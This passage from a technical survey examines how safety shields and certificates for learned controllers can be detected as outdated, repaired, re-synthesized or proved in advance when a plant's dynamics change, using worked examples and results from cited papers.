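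Whether repair or shielding takes less time overall depends on how often the machine meets the obstacles. Repair happens once, while the shield's checks and corrections take about 2.9 seconds per run on B1 and 0.8 on B2. Repair therefore saves time overall after about 33 runs on B1 and 146 on B2. Shielding takes less time for an obstacle that will soon be gone, and Lv and colleagues agree that it suits temporary changes better. Their proof also checks the certificate on a grid of points that grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so the method may not scale to a system like the 8-car platoon.

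Comparable measurements for changed dynamics seem to be missing. One could keep the network fixed, change a plant parameter in steps, synthesize a correct shield at each step, and compare the shielded network's reward with the rewards of the program alone and a retrained network. This would show how much the plant can change before the old network is no longer worth keeping.

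## Detecting the change and getting the new model right

When Zhu and colleagues tested changed environments, they lengthened the pole in the simulator and gave the synthesis algorithm the new length. On a real machine, someone has to notice the change and measure it before re-synthesis can start. Until a new shield is in place, the old one keeps running, although its proof may no longer hold and its predictions may be wrong.

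### From the change to the new shield

How much work lies between a change and a working shield depends on whether the rules or the physics changed.

| Stage | Someone announces a tighter limit | The physics changes |
|---|---|---|
| Change | At a date known in advance | At an unknown moment |
| Detection | Not needed | From measurements that disagree with predictions |
| Identification | The announcement states the new unsafe states | From data, with some error |
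| Re-synthesis | Can finish before the limit applies | Starts after the change |
| Replacement | When the state is inside the new invariant | When the state is inside the new invariant |

The Segway's tighter limits are an announced change, and the pendulum's extra mass is a physical one. The new obstacle in the self-driving benchmark falls between the two. The rule against collisions stays the same, but a person or a sensor has to find the obstacle. If its true edge extends beyond the region marked unsafe, the error affects the unsafe-state condition, not the step condition.

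An unnoticed physical change can make a shield fail, as the one-dimensional system s′ = s + 0.1(θs + u) shows. Suppose θ jumps from 1 to 4 when s is 0.5, and the network and the old program both output −3s. The real state then grows by 10 percent per step, while the shield predicts that it will shrink by 20 percent. The shield passes the network's actions for ten steps, in which s rises to 1.30. On the eleventh step the predicted state, 1.04, lies outside the invariant, so the shield intervenes. But its program also outputs −3s, so s keeps growing and reaches 1.57, which is unsafe, on the twelfth step.

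The shield could have raised an alarm much earlier. It predicted a state of 0.4 after the first step, but a sensor would have measured 0.55. After the eighth step the state was 1.07, outside the invariant, which cannot happen while the proof holds. The runtime rule of Zhu and colleagues checks for neither a wrong prediction nor a state outside the invariant, although comparing the last prediction with the new measurement would take almost no computation.

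Sensor errors make the comparison harder. Suppose each reading can be wrong by up to 0.01. Even with the right model, the prediction and the measurement can differ by up to 0.021, because the error in the old reading also enters the prediction. An alarm threshold of 0.021 gives no false alarms, but it guarantees detection of the jump to θ = 4 only when |s| exceeds 0.14. A controller that holds the state close to zero can therefore hide a change in θ. In this example the alarm still comes in time, since the state takes 25 steps to get from 0.14 to the unsafe region. A worse sensor or a faster instability would leave less time.

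If the noise has no fixed limit, any threshold will sometimes give a false alarm, and testing at every step creates many chances for one. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that controls the false-alarm rate within an episode, no matter when it stops. The monitor needs no model. It checks for statistical evidence that the observed motion no longer satisfies a certificate's drift condition, which is the counterpart of the step condition for systems with random behaviour.

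Such a test would have little data if it checked the step condition of a programmatic shield directly, because the condition covers only steps in which the program acts, and a shield that seldom intervenes produces few of them. Comparing predictions with measurements uses every step, whichever controller acted.

### Control during the gap

After an alarm, something has to control the machine for the minutes that identification and re-synthesis take. A train can brake and wait, but an inverted pendulum falls over if its controller stops. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes handing control to a verified safe controller when the assumptions behind the learned one no longer hold. The shield's own program is not a reliable fallback, because it was verified only for the dynamics that the alarm has called into question. In the example, it would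 drive the system into the unsafe region just as the network does.

The backup needs a proof that still holds after the change. With the program u = −6s, the next state is (0.4 + 0.1θ)s, so the old certificate E(s) = s² − 1 proves it safe for every θ from −14 to 6. If an engineer had kept this program in reserve, it could have taken over at s = 0.55, after the first wrong prediction, and brought the state towards zero while the solver searched for a better program. It pushes twice as hard as −3s, so the motor must be strong enough. It also helps only with changes inside the range proved in advance.

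### How an estimation error enters the proof

Once the alarm has sounded, someone has to estimate the new dynamics, and the solver will treat the estimate as exact. Let s′ be the state that really follows s under the program, and ŝ′ the state that follows according to the estimated model. The step condition requires E(s′) − E(s) to be zero or negative, and this difference splits into two parts:

E(s′) − E(s) = [E(ŝ′) − E(s)] + [E(s′) − E(ŝ′)]

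The solver proves that the first bracket is never positive. The proof does not cover the second bracket, which is the effect of the estimation error. The condition holds on the real machine only if the first bracket is negative enough to offset the second.

Suppose the estimate is θ = 4 and the new program is u = −6s. The first bracket is −0.36s². If the true θ exceeds the estimate by Δ, the second bracket is (0.16Δ + 0.01Δ²)s², so the sum stays at or below zero as long as Δ is at most 2. The program u = −3s had the same tolerance at θ = 1. The solver would also accept u = −5s, which tolerates an error of 1, and u = −4s, which tolerates none. Imitating the old network makes this worse, because a network that outputs −3s biases the search towards the programs with the least tolerance.

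An error in the pendulum's mass matters most where the program applies the most torque. If the estimated mass is 1 kg, the true mass is 1.3 kg and the length is 1 m, and the program −12.05η − 5.87ω acts at the upper limit of both initial ranges, the model predicts that the angular velocity falls at 2.90 radians per second squared. It actually falls at 1.46, about half the predicted rate, because the true mass is 30 percent higher than the estimate.

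The machine has to gather data to make its estimate good enough. Zhu and colleagues assume fitting a normal distribution at runtime gives accurate bounds on the disturbance in their model. But a normal distribution has no largest value, so a bound taken from it holds only with some probability. Also, measurements from before the change describe the wrong disturbance.

In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) track this probability. Their proof contains bounds on unknown quantities, and statistical inference tightens the bounds while the system runs. Each new bound uses up part of the total probability of failure that the designer tolerates, typically a small value such as one in a million. The rule for choosing measurements must not depend on their values, since an agent that discarded the unfavourable ones could make any bound appear justified.

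If n independent measurements each have Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, their average gives a bound with a margin of about 4.75σ/√n at a failure probability of one in a million. In the one-dimensional system, if the current state is known exactly and the noise in the next state has a standard deviation of 0.01, each step measures θ with a standard deviation of 0.1/|s|. Identification is therefore slowest when the machine is running smoothly and s stays near zero. At s = 0.5, a single step gives a margin of 0.95, which is within the tolerance of the program −6s. At s = 0.05, reaching the tolerance takes 23 steps for −6s and 91 for −5s.

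Feng and colleagues replace a bound only when they find a tighter one, which is right for a quantity that stays constant. But if a load shifts during a run, the earlier measurements describe the old mass and the bound may be false, so the system still needs a way to detect the change and restart the inference.

### Discarding models that the data contradict

A designer can avoid estimation by preparing proofs for several possible environments and using data to choose among them. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with a finite set of models. Each contains differential equations, a control program, a safety property, and a formal proof that the program preserves the property. The theorem prover KeYmaera X generates two runtime checks from each model. One checks whether the verified program permits an action, and the other checks whether the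 equations allow the resulting state.

At every step, the algorithm removes the models whose equations do not allow what just happened, then offers the learning agent only actions that are safe under all the remaining models. No observation can contradict an accurate model, so if the set contains one, the algorithm never removes it and offers only actions that are safe under it. Fulton and Platzer use this argument to prove that the system never enters an unsafe state. The guarantee is not probabilistic, but it requires that the set contain an accurate model and that some action be safe under all the remaining models at once.

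Suppose the set for the one-dimensional system contains θ = 1, 2.5 and 4. From s = 0.5 with u = −1.5, the models predict 0.4, 0.475 and 0.55. A measurement of 0.55 leaves only θ = 4, whose program is ready, so no synthesis is needed. If the true θ is 3, the next state is 0.5, which matches none of the three predictions, and the set becomes empty. The published algorithm then permits every action, because no model remains under which an action could be unsafe. An engineer should treat an empty set as an alarm and switch to a backup.

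A mid-run change causes the same problem. Once the data have ruled out every model except θ = 1, a jump to θ = 4 rules out that one too. Fulton and Platzer restore the full set of models whenever the agent starts a new subtask, and they tested this on a simulated car that must cross an intersection and then avoid a pedestrian. The restoration is sound if every possible end state of one subtask is a safe starting state for the next. An alarm could trigger the same restoration after an unexpected change, provided that the current state is safe under the restored models.

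The designer must produce the candidate models. Fulton and Platzer provide a library of updates that change the equations, the program and the proof together. One replaces the symbol for maximum braking force with a measured value, another adds a disturbance, and another makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle. A larger set of candidates is more likely to include the correct model, but it also restricts the agent more, since each action must be safe under every candidate. One version of the algorithm therefore favours actions whose results will distinguish the models. If in every state there is a safe action that can expose each wrong model, the probability that a wrong model remains in the set tends to zero.

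They tested the method on simulated adaptive cruise control, in which an unknown factor multiplies the relative acceleration of two cars. The factor changed only between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes of at most 100 steps, the method had no safety violations, avoided 204 more crashes than an earlier method that used a single model, and collected more reward. The test confirms the theorem in the case it covers, but it does not show what happens when the true model is not in the set. The simulation used monitors translated by hand from verified code into Python, and the proof does not cover translation mistakes.

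### Repairing the assumptions after a surprise

*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* describes RepairRL, a method that does not need the true model in advance. It applies to finite-state systems, which the designer describes with true-or-false variables. A GR(1) specification consists of assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the system must meet as long as the assumptions hold.

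In the Minepump benchmark, a controller pumps water out of a mine. It must pump when the water is high, and it must not pump when there is methane, because of the risk of an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two guarantees contradict each other and the shield has no permitted action. RepairRL handles this in five steps:

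1. An environment checker compares each observed step with the assumptions and raises a flag when one fails.
2. The agent's normal operation pauses.
3. A learner based on inductive logic programming, which finds logical rules that fit given examples, weakens the assumptions until they allow the observed events.
4. A synthesizer checks whether any controller can still meet the guarantees. If none can, it produces a strategy by which the environment would defeat them, and the learner uses this strategy to weaken the guarantees.
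5. The synthesizer builds a new shield from the repaired specification.

For the mine, the repair drops the failed assumption and requires pumping only when the water is high and there is no methane. It could have weakened the methane rule instead. The choice rests on the judgement that an explosion is worse than a flood, which cannot be derived from the logic.

The new shield enforces the repaired guarantees as long as the repaired assumptions hold, and both may be weaker than the originals. The soundness theorem also implies that the repaired guarantees are achievable from the current state, so the system can continue without restarting. A new barrier certificate does not ensure this, since the current state may lie outside its invariant. RepairRL can ensure it because it may give up part of the original guarantees.

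Some assumptions cannot be checked. For example, the shield's guarantee that high water always clears eventually depends on the assumption that the methane will at some point be gone for two steps in a row. However long the methane has lasted, it could still clear later, so the checker can only issue a warning after a long wait.

The Minepump experiment trained networks for 200,000 steps in an environment that respected the original assumptions, then evaluated them in one that violated those assumptions. Success means meeting the repaired guarantees, and rewards closer to zero are better.

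| Controller | Success after the change | Average reward after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Network without a shield | 0% | −672 |
| Network with a fixed shield for both original guarantees | 0% | −747 |
| Network with RepairRL | 100% | −765 |
| Fixed logical controller built from the repaired rules | 100% | −1,018 |

RepairRL kept most of the network's advantage over the fixed controller, and its shield overrode 19 percent of the network's actions, while the fixed shield overrode 40 percent.

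The other test used the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers before its oxygen runs out. The original specification assumes that each step under water uses one unit of oxygen. In the evaluation, the rate doubled once the oxygen fell to 48 of its 64 units. RepairRL changed the assumption to allow either rate, dropped two rescue goals that were no longer achievable, and kept the rule that oxygen must never reach zero. It met this rule in every evaluation run, whereas the fixed shield built from the original specification always failed. Its average reward was 58.8, compared with 75.6 for a shield that had the repaired rules from the start. With five training runs each and standard errors of 20 and 14, that difference may be due to chance.

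Both tests make detection easy because the variables are exact, so one contradictory step proves that an assumption has failed. The pause for repair is also harmless, because a step-based simulation waits while the repair runs, whereas the water in a real mine would keep rising. The paper lists the repair loop as a possible bottleneck when specifications are large or repairs are frequent, and says that rich continuous dynamics may be hard to translate into discrete variables. RepairRL therefore can't directly replace re-synthesis on a pendulum.

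### Learning the dynamics while the system runs

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, do without both a list of models and a repair step. Their shield continually re-estimates the dynamics, and the hidden parameters may include mass, friction and gravity. A model called a function encoder predicts the next state as a weighted sum of fixed neural networks:

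ŝ′ = b₁g₁(s, a) + b₂g₂(s, a) + … + bₖgₖ(s, a)

The networks g₁ to gₖ are trained in advance, and only the weights b₁ to bₖ change at runtime. A least-squares fit to observed steps determines the weights, and the fit is fast because it involves only a k × k matrix. The policy receives the weights as extra inputs, so it can also adapt without retraining.

The shield lets the policy act unchecked while the system is far from any hazard. Near a hazard, it samples several actions from the policy and predicts the result of each. An action's score is the predicted distance to the hazard minus a safety margin. The shield picks at random among the best actions with positive scores. If there are none, it takes the action with the highest score, which may be unsafe.

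The margin comes from conformal prediction, a method that turns a record of past prediction errors into a bound on the next one. With 99 recorded errors and a tolerated failure rate of 2 percent, the basic version uses the 98th smallest error, which is the second largest. This is valid if past and future errors behave alike, and a sudden change breaks that condition. If the record always holds the latest 99 errors, the first large error after a change becomes the largest value, and the second largest is at most the old maximum. The margin therefore stays too small until another large error arrives. Kwon and colleagues use an adaptive version whose threshold follows recent errors, but it too can react only to errors that have already occurred.

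Their guarantee is probabilistic. If each prediction error stays within its margin with probability at least 1 − δ, the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

δ + ε(1 − δ)

where ε, a number between 0 and 1, allows for steps at which the shield finds no safe action. With the δ of 0.02 used in the experiments, and ε equal to 0, the bound permits 20 unsafe steps in every 1,000. If ε is 0.05, it permits 69. Nobody can guarantee that ε is 0 without complete knowledge of the dynamics, as Kwon and colleagues acknowledge. A barrier certificate permits no unsafe steps, but only on a machine that matches the model. The adaptive shield also typically looks only one or two steps ahead, so it can enter a state that is still safe but from which no action can prevent a later violation.

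The experiments used two simulated robots and four tasks, such as reaching a target without touching obstacles. Five parameters varied between episodes. Their values ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 in training and fell outside that range in testing (0.15 to 0.3 and 1.7 to 2.5), where there were also more obstacles. The competing methods received the true parameter values, while the adaptive shield had to infer them. Combined with a training objective that discourages risky actions, the shield balanced reward and safety better than the competing methods across the tasks, though it did not eliminate violations. It made episodes take 5 to 45 percent longer to run.

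These results are encouraging for parameters outside the training range, but each policy configuration had only three training runs. The parameters also stayed fixed within an episode, so the experiments do not test the shield with a load that shifts while the robot is moving. The method also needs a data set in advance, here 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. Kwon and colleagues warn that the shield may fail if these data cover extreme dynamics poorly, and that users may trust it too much.

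### Evidence from physical machines

The experiments so far in this section all took place in simulation, as did the four re-synthesis tests of 2019. A limited search found no study that covers the whole process on a physical machine, from detecting an unannounced change to identifying the new model and re-synthesizing a programmatic shield.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that SafeDPA, which places a safety filter over learned components, adapted to unseen disturbances in hardware tests on a radio-controlled car. Another method, VELM, learns an interpretable model of the environment, computes which states the system can reach, and synthesizes a shield from the result. The survey warns against calling all such systems "safe" without qualification. A formal proof about an abstract model, a proof that allows for bounded disturbances, and a successful hardware test support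 different claims.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) shows that a model can be inaccurate even without a later change. The method analyses a controller in advance and uses the results at runtime to construct a region in which the controller is safe. It stayed safe in simulation, but the physical system had dynamics missing from the model, so the prediction horizon had to be adjusted to add a safety margin. The runtime calculation fit well within the 50-millisecond control period, taking 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst.

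## Reusing the old proof or proving a range of environments in advance

The algorithm of Zhu and colleagues discards the old program and invariant, although many changes leave most of the old proof intact. An engineer can instead try to repair the old proof, or can prove safety in advance for a range of environments, so that a change within the range needs no repair. Researchers have developed both ideas, but mostly for other kinds of certificate than programmatic shields. These include neural networks that bound a probability of failure, tables of the states from which no controller can prevent a crash, and proofs in a formal logic. The reported running times and success rates come from those settings, so for a two-coefficient program with a polynomial certificate, one can work out mathematically whether an idea carries over, but not how much time it would save.

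### When only part of the state space has changed

*VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) shows how to calculate what remains of a guarantee after the dynamics change in part of the state space. For example, a puddle on a warehouse floor changes how a robot moves only where the floor is wet. The method needs to know which region of the state space the change affects, but it does not need a model of the new dynamics.

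The guarantee is a probability because random disturbances act on the robot at every step. A reach-avoid certificate is a function C, never negative, which proves that the robot reaches its target without entering an unsafe state with probability at least ρ. It meets three conditions:

1. C(x) ≤ 1 at every initial state x.
2. C(x) ≥ 1/(1 − ρ) at every unsafe state x.
3. At every state outside the target, either C(x) ≥ 1/(1 − ρ), or C falls by at least some fixed ε > 0 on average in the next step.

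For ρ = 0.88, the threshold 1/(1 − ρ) is 8.33. A quantity that is never negative, starts at 1 or below and does not rise on average reaches 8.33 with probability at most 1/8.33, or 0.12, because otherwise its average would exceed 1. The robot also cannot wander forever, because C would keep falling on average and have to drop below zero. It therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least 0.88.

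Suppose the dynamics may now be different in a region R, and let ρ′ be a probability no higher than ρ. Condition 1 still holds because it does not involve ρ or the dynamics. Condition 2 still holds because 1/(1 − ρ′) is no higher than the old threshold. Outside R the robot moves as before, so the average change in C over the next step is the same as before, even if that step ends inside R. Inside R the robot might do anything, including stop for good, in which case C would not fall at all. Condition 3 can then hold only if C(x) ≥ 1/(1 − ρ′) everywhere in R. If inf C is the lowest value of C in R (strictly, its infimum), this requires inf C ≥ 1/(1 − ρ′), which rearranges to ρ′ ≤ 1 − 1/inf C. The highest probability that the old certificate still proves is therefore

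new probability = min(ρ, 1 − 1/inf C)

In the main example of Lutz and colleagues, a robot moves from one room to the next with a certified probability of 0.88, and a nearby room becomes unusable. The new probability is 0.70, which corresponds to a lowest value of C of about 3.33 in that room, since 1 − 1/3.33 is about 0.70. A lowest value of 8.33 or more would have kept the probability at 0.88. At 1 or below, the old proof guarantees nothing. This always happens if the changed region contains an initial state, because C is at most 1 there. It also happens after a change in mass, which alters the motion everywhere, so the method suits puddles and obstacles but doesn't help with a heavier load.

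Finding the exact minimum of a neural network over a region is hard, so VeRecycle computes lower and upper bounds on it by passing ranges of inputs through the network. It uses the lower bound for the guarantee, which keeps the result sound. If even the upper bound gives too low a probability, dividing the region more finely will not help.

Lutz and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot in a building with nine rooms. They combined nine moves between rooms with seven possible locations of the change to get 63 tasks, and ran each with five random seeds. For comparison, they ran an existing certification method that treated the changed room as unsafe, an assumption as pessimistic as VeRecycle's.

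Training a new certificate from scratch took about 919 seconds on average, and VeRecycle was three orders of magnitude faster. VeRecycle also proved a higher probability, 0.59 on average against 0.51, probably because training from scratch often produces a worse certificate than the existing one. Continuing to train the old certificate took about a tenth as long as training from scratch. It proved higher probabilities than VeRecycle on average, but took more than a hundred times as long.

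VeRecycle does worse than continued training when the old certificate is loose, meaning that C is low in rooms that the robot has no reason to enter. The three conditions allow this. A change in such a room then greatly lowers the guaranteed probability, although the robot would seldom go there. Only two of the nine original certificates were tight, and for these VeRecycle did as well as continued training (0.65 against 0.64). For the loose ones, continued training could first raise the low values of C.

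The method is more useful when the robot can choose between routes. Lutz and colleagues certify each move separately and multiply the probabilities along a route. After a spill in a room on the original route, the guarantee for that route was zero, but a detour of four other moves still had a guarantee of 0.88 × 0.84 × 0.75 × 0.62, or about 0.34. Averaged over the seven locations of the change, the guarantee for the best remaining route was 0.38 with VeRecycle, 0.42 with continued training and 0.20 with certificates from scratch. The gap between VeRecycle and continued training came from the two rooms next to the target (0.24 against 0.40), where a change affected the loose certificates of both possible final moves. These guarantees are low for a machine that could hurt someone, and the system has only two state variables.

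A similar check works for a programmatic shield. Under the verified program, the barrier certificate E never rises, so for any c ≥ 0 the smaller set of states with E ≤ −c is also closed under the program. If the dynamics have changed only in a region R, the engineer looks for a c such that E ≤ −c at every initial state and E > −c everywhere in R. The smaller set then lies outside R, where the dynamics are unchanged, so it is an invariant of the changed system. The only change to the shield is that it compares E with −c instead of 0 at runtime.

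In the one-dimensional system s′ = s + 0.1(θs + u) with θ = 1 and u = −3s, the certificate is E(s) = s² − 1 and the initial states extend to |s| = 0.5, where E is −0.75. If the dynamics change wherever |s| exceeds 0.8, setting c = 0.36 keeps the shielded system within |s| ≤ 0.8 without a new program or a solver. If the change extends inwards to |s| = 0.5, no value of c works. Unlike the probabilistic certificate, this certificate either keeps its full guarantee or loses it completely.

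### Restarting a computation from its old result

When the dynamics change everywhere, the old result can still be a good starting point. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes, for each state on a grid, how close the system will come to the unsafe states under the best control and the worst disturbances. Let l(x) be the distance from x to the unsafe states, negative inside them, and let V(x) be the smallest l along the resulting path. If V(x) is positive, the controller can keep the system safe when it starts at x. The standard computation starts with V = l and works backwards in time. Each round replaces V(x) with the smaller of l(x) and the best value of V the controller can guarantee one short step later, and the computation stops when the values no longer change.

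Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations*, use what they call a warm start, beginning from the old V instead of l. They prove that the final result never marks an unsafe state as safe, and that it is exact if the starting values are nowhere lower than the correct new ones. This is the case when the environment gets harder because the unsafe set grows, the control gets weaker or the disturbances get stronger. The rounds then only have to lower V. If the environment gets easier, they have to raise V and can get stuck before reaching the correct values. Starting with V = 0 everywhere, for example, gave a slightly too cautious result. In almost all their trials, however, the computation reached the exact result.

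The direction of the change also determines whether an engineer can use a result before the computation finishes. If the change makes the problem easier, V starts too low, so every intermediate result is conservative and therefore usable. If it makes the problem harder, as when motors weaken, V starts too high and overestimates safety until the computation finishes, so no partial result is usable.

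The first six tests in the table use a point moving along a line, described by its position and velocity. The last two use a quadcopter model with ten state variables, which Herbert and colleagues split into two parts with four variables each and a third with two.

| Change | Standard | Warm start | Standard ÷ warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| More unsafe states | 6.4 s | 6.0 s | 1.1 |
| Fewer unsafe states | 6.0 s | 9.3 s | 0.6 |
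| Weaker control | 6.5 s | 6.0 s | 1.1 |
| Stronger control | 6.8 s | 6.1 s | 1.1 |
| Larger disturbances | 21.4 s | 7.7 s | 2.8 |
| Smaller disturbances | 6.0 s | 11.7 s | 0.5 |
| Quadcopter, heavier and in more wind | 3.7 h | 2.8 h | 1.3 |
| Quadcopter, lighter and in less wind | 0.68 h | 0.67 h | 1.0 |

Herbert and colleagues report that the warm start is 1.6 times faster than the standard computation, which matches the mean ratio for the four harder environments. Across all eight tests the mean is 1.2, and the warm start was slower in two of them. Much of the gain comes from the single test with larger disturbances. In the harder quadcopter test, the mass rose from 5 to 5.25 and the bound on the horizontal disturbance from 1 to 1.5. These changes are modest, but the warm start still took 2.8 hours, which is far too long to wait in flight.

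*Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Herbert, Choi and colleagues, 2021) later made the updates much faster by combining the warm start with a coarse grid, which gives a quick rough answer that a finer grid then refines. The paper updates the safe set of a similar quadcopter after a new estimate of the wind. With the model split into parts, the standard computation took 3.1 hours, the warm start reduced this to 22 minutes, and the coarse grid reduced it to about 2 minutes. The warm start alone was 8.5 times faster here, so its speedup depends heavily on how the environment changes. In simulated flights with other software running, an update took 207 seconds on average.

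In the framework they extend, the system retreats into a smaller level set of the old V, where the old assumptions about the disturbances still hold, while the new computation runs. This is the same idea as replacing E ≤ 0 with E ≤ −c, and it makes the controller more cautious than necessary for a few minutes. The new guarantee holds only with high probability, because the wind bounds come from a statistical estimate.

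To warm-start the synthesis of a programmatic shield, the engineer could begin the random search at the old coefficients instead of at zero. The engineer can also try the old certificate on each new program before using the solver to find a new certificate. The old certificate is enough for the one-dimensional system with θ = 4 and u = −6s.

### Transferring a certificate to a different system

That example works because the new program makes the changed system move exactly as the old one did. In *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems*, Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues (2026) study the general case, in which one system imitates another only approximately. They use a known certificate b₁ for a simple system to construct a certificate b₂ for a more complicated one. Their certificates are control barrier functions, which have the opposite sign to E, so the safe set is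 the set of states with b ≥ 0.

A simulation function V(x₁, x₂) connects the two systems. (This V is unrelated to the value function in reachability.) It measures the gap between a state x₁ of the simple system and a state x₂ of the complicated one, and it has to meet two requirements. A small V must imply that the outputs of the two systems, such as their positions, are close together. There must also be a rule that translates each action of the complicated system into an action of the simple one in such a way that V shrinks at a known rate. For each x₂, let Π(x₂) be the state of the simple system with the smallest gap to x₂. The transferred certificate is

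b₂(x₂) = b₁(Π(x₂)) − φ(V(Π(x₂), x₂))

The first term is the old certificate at the closest matching state. The second is a safety margin, which is zero when the match is perfect and grows with the gap. Subtracting the margin shrinks the safe set, so the complicated system must stay further from danger where the simple system represents it poorly.

The margin must satisfy

φ′(s) α_V(s) ≥ α_b(φ(s)) + r(s)

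for every possible gap s. Here α_V is the rate at which the gap closes, α_b is the rate at which the old certificate allows b₁ to fall, and r is the effect of any remaining mismatch between the dynamics. The left side is how fast the margin shrinks as the gap closes, and this has to make up for everything on the right. Each function takes a single number, so finding φ does not get harder as the systems gain state variables. If there is no mismatch and the two rates are proportional to their arguments, with constants c_V and c_b, it is enough to make φ(s) proportional to s to the power c_b/c_V.

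The difficult part is finding V and the rule that translates the actions, and Bousias and colleagues hope to learn both from data. They demonstrate the transfer on a simulated quadrotor that flies between spherical obstacles. The simple system is a point that can accelerate in any direction. The quadrotor avoided every obstacle, but the test provides little evidence about the margin. The matching state copies the quadrotor's position and velocity, so the gap at that state and φ are always zero. The spare distance in the flight came from the enlarged radii of the obstacles.

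The argument also has a gap, because the proof assumes that the inequality for b₁ holds for every action of the simple system, whereas a control barrier function only guarantees that some action satisfies it. The complicated system may be unable to produce that action. For example, a level quadrotor flying horizontally towards an obstacle at its own height cannot slow down by changing its thrust, which points straight up, so it has to tilt first. A designer therefore has to show separately that the quadrotor always has an action that satisfies the transferred condition.

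Some changes in plant parameters need no re-synthesis. In the pendulum's equations, the mass appears only in the term a/(ml²). If the mass rises from 1 to 1.3 kg and the controller multiplies every action by 1.3, the pendulum moves exactly as before. The program −12.05η − 5.87ω becomes −15.67η − 7.63ω, and the old certificate proves it safe without a solver. The neural policy can also stay, with its outputs multiplied by 1.3, and performs as well as before. The shield must use the new mass in its predictions, and the motor must be able to supply 30 percent more torque. Re-synthesis for the heavier pendulum took almost ten minutes in 2019.

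A longer rod is harder because it also changes the gravity term (g/l) sin η. The controller would have to add a multiple of sin η to its action to restore the old motion. A linear program can only approximate that multiple, so the engineer would have to check the certificate again.

### Proving a range of environments in advance

All the methods so far start work after the change. The oldest way to avoid this is to prove safety in advance for any disturbance within a bound large enough to cover the expected changes. The model of Zhu and colleagues allows bounded disturbances of this kind. Such a proof holds even if the disturbance varies from step to step, so it covers a load that shifts while the machine is running, but it has to assume the worst value at every step.

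The one-dimensional system shows how restrictive a shield for a whole range of environments can be. Suppose θ may lie anywhere between 1 and 4 and the shield must keep s at or below 1. At s = 0.9, a shield built for θ = 1 would accept any action up to 0.1, so the network could push slightly outwards. A shield for the whole range must also be safe for θ = 4, so it accepts only actions of −2.6 or less. If θ is really 1, almost all of this caution is unnecessary, and experience with the machine does not reduce it.

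One program can also cover only a limited range of θ. The program u = −6s is safe for θ from −14 to 6, and pushing harder or more gently shifts this range but leaves its width at 20.

**Proofs with adjustable bounds.** Feng and colleagues use statistical bounds that tighten at runtime, and they reduce unnecessary caution by keeping these bounds as symbols in the proof. In one of their examples, a train must stop before a point e on the track. The controller chooses an acceleration u between −B and A, but the train's real acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. The value of θ depends on how well the brakes and motor work, and φ could come from a steady slope.

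A train that slows down at a constant rate b from speed v needs v/b seconds to stop and covers v²/(2b) metres, because its average speed is v/2. If measurements have shown that θ is at least θ₁ and φ is at most φ₁, full braking slows the train by at least θ₁B − φ₁. The invariant therefore requires

x + v²/(2(θ₁B − φ₁)) ≤ e

where x is the train's position, and θ₁B − φ₁ must be positive. The shield accepts an action only if the train could still stop in time after accelerating for one full control period under the worst values that the bounds allow. Otherwise it brakes.

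At 20 m/s, with B = 2 m/s² and φ₁ = 0, the train must keep 400/(2 × 0.5 × 2) = 200 metres of free track if θ₁ is 0.5. After measurements raise θ₁ to 0.9, it needs only 111 metres. With 150 metres of free track, the highest permitted speed rises from 17.3 to 23.2 m/s. The same proof covers both values of θ₁, so the train can use the looser limits without new verification.

To measure θ, the shield compares the train's acceleration under two different commands. The difference in acceleration divided by the difference in commands is θ plus some noise, because φ cancels out. The shield therefore cannot measure θ if the train always receives the same command, however long the train runs.

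The proof allows the bounds to tighten but never to loosen. Suppose the train is 150 metres from e at 20 m/s with θ₁ = 0.9. It needs 111 metres to stop, so it is inside the invariant. If θ₁ went back to 0.5, the train would need 200 metres, which would put it outside the invariant, and no action could bring it back. Feng and colleagues therefore require the designer to prove that a tighter bound never turns a safe state into an unsafe one. Because the bounds never loosen, the shield no longer protects against conditions it has ruled out as it learns. If rain did reduce θ to 0.5 at that moment, the train could not stop in time. A shield that had kept the original bound would not have let it travel so fast so close to e.

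Some unknown quantities, such as the effect of the track's slope, vary from place to place. The designer assumes a limit k on how much such a quantity can change per metre. A measurement at one point then gives a bound everywhere else, which becomes looser by k for each metre of distance. If the slope adds at most 0.1 m/s² at one point and k is 0.001, it adds at most 0.3 m/s² 200 metres away. The proof accounts for this loosening as the train moves.

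Feng and colleagues tested their method on four simulated case studies, one of them in two versions. They compared learning agents with no shield, an adaptive shield, and a shield that kept its original bounds. The first three columns of numbers show the average reward after training, and the last shows how often the unshielded agent crashed during training.

| Case study | What the agent does not know | No shield | Adaptive shield | Fixed bounds | Crashes without a shield |
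|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | Slope of the track | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train on varying tracks, irregular slopes and accurate sensor | Slope of the track | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Train on varying tracks, regular slopes and noisy sensor | Slope of the track | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| Robot crossing a river at night | Position of the bridge | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | Whether the intruder follows the avoidance rules | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

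Neither kind of shield allowed any crashes, during training or afterwards. The column for fixed bounds shows how much performance a range proof gives up if the system never learns where in the range it is. The train on varying tracks lost about 40 percent of its reward, and the robot never learned to cross the river. The adaptive shield recovered most of this loss. In the river task, unlike the others, the unknown quantity is part of the safety specification rather than the dynamics. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to walk to the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge.

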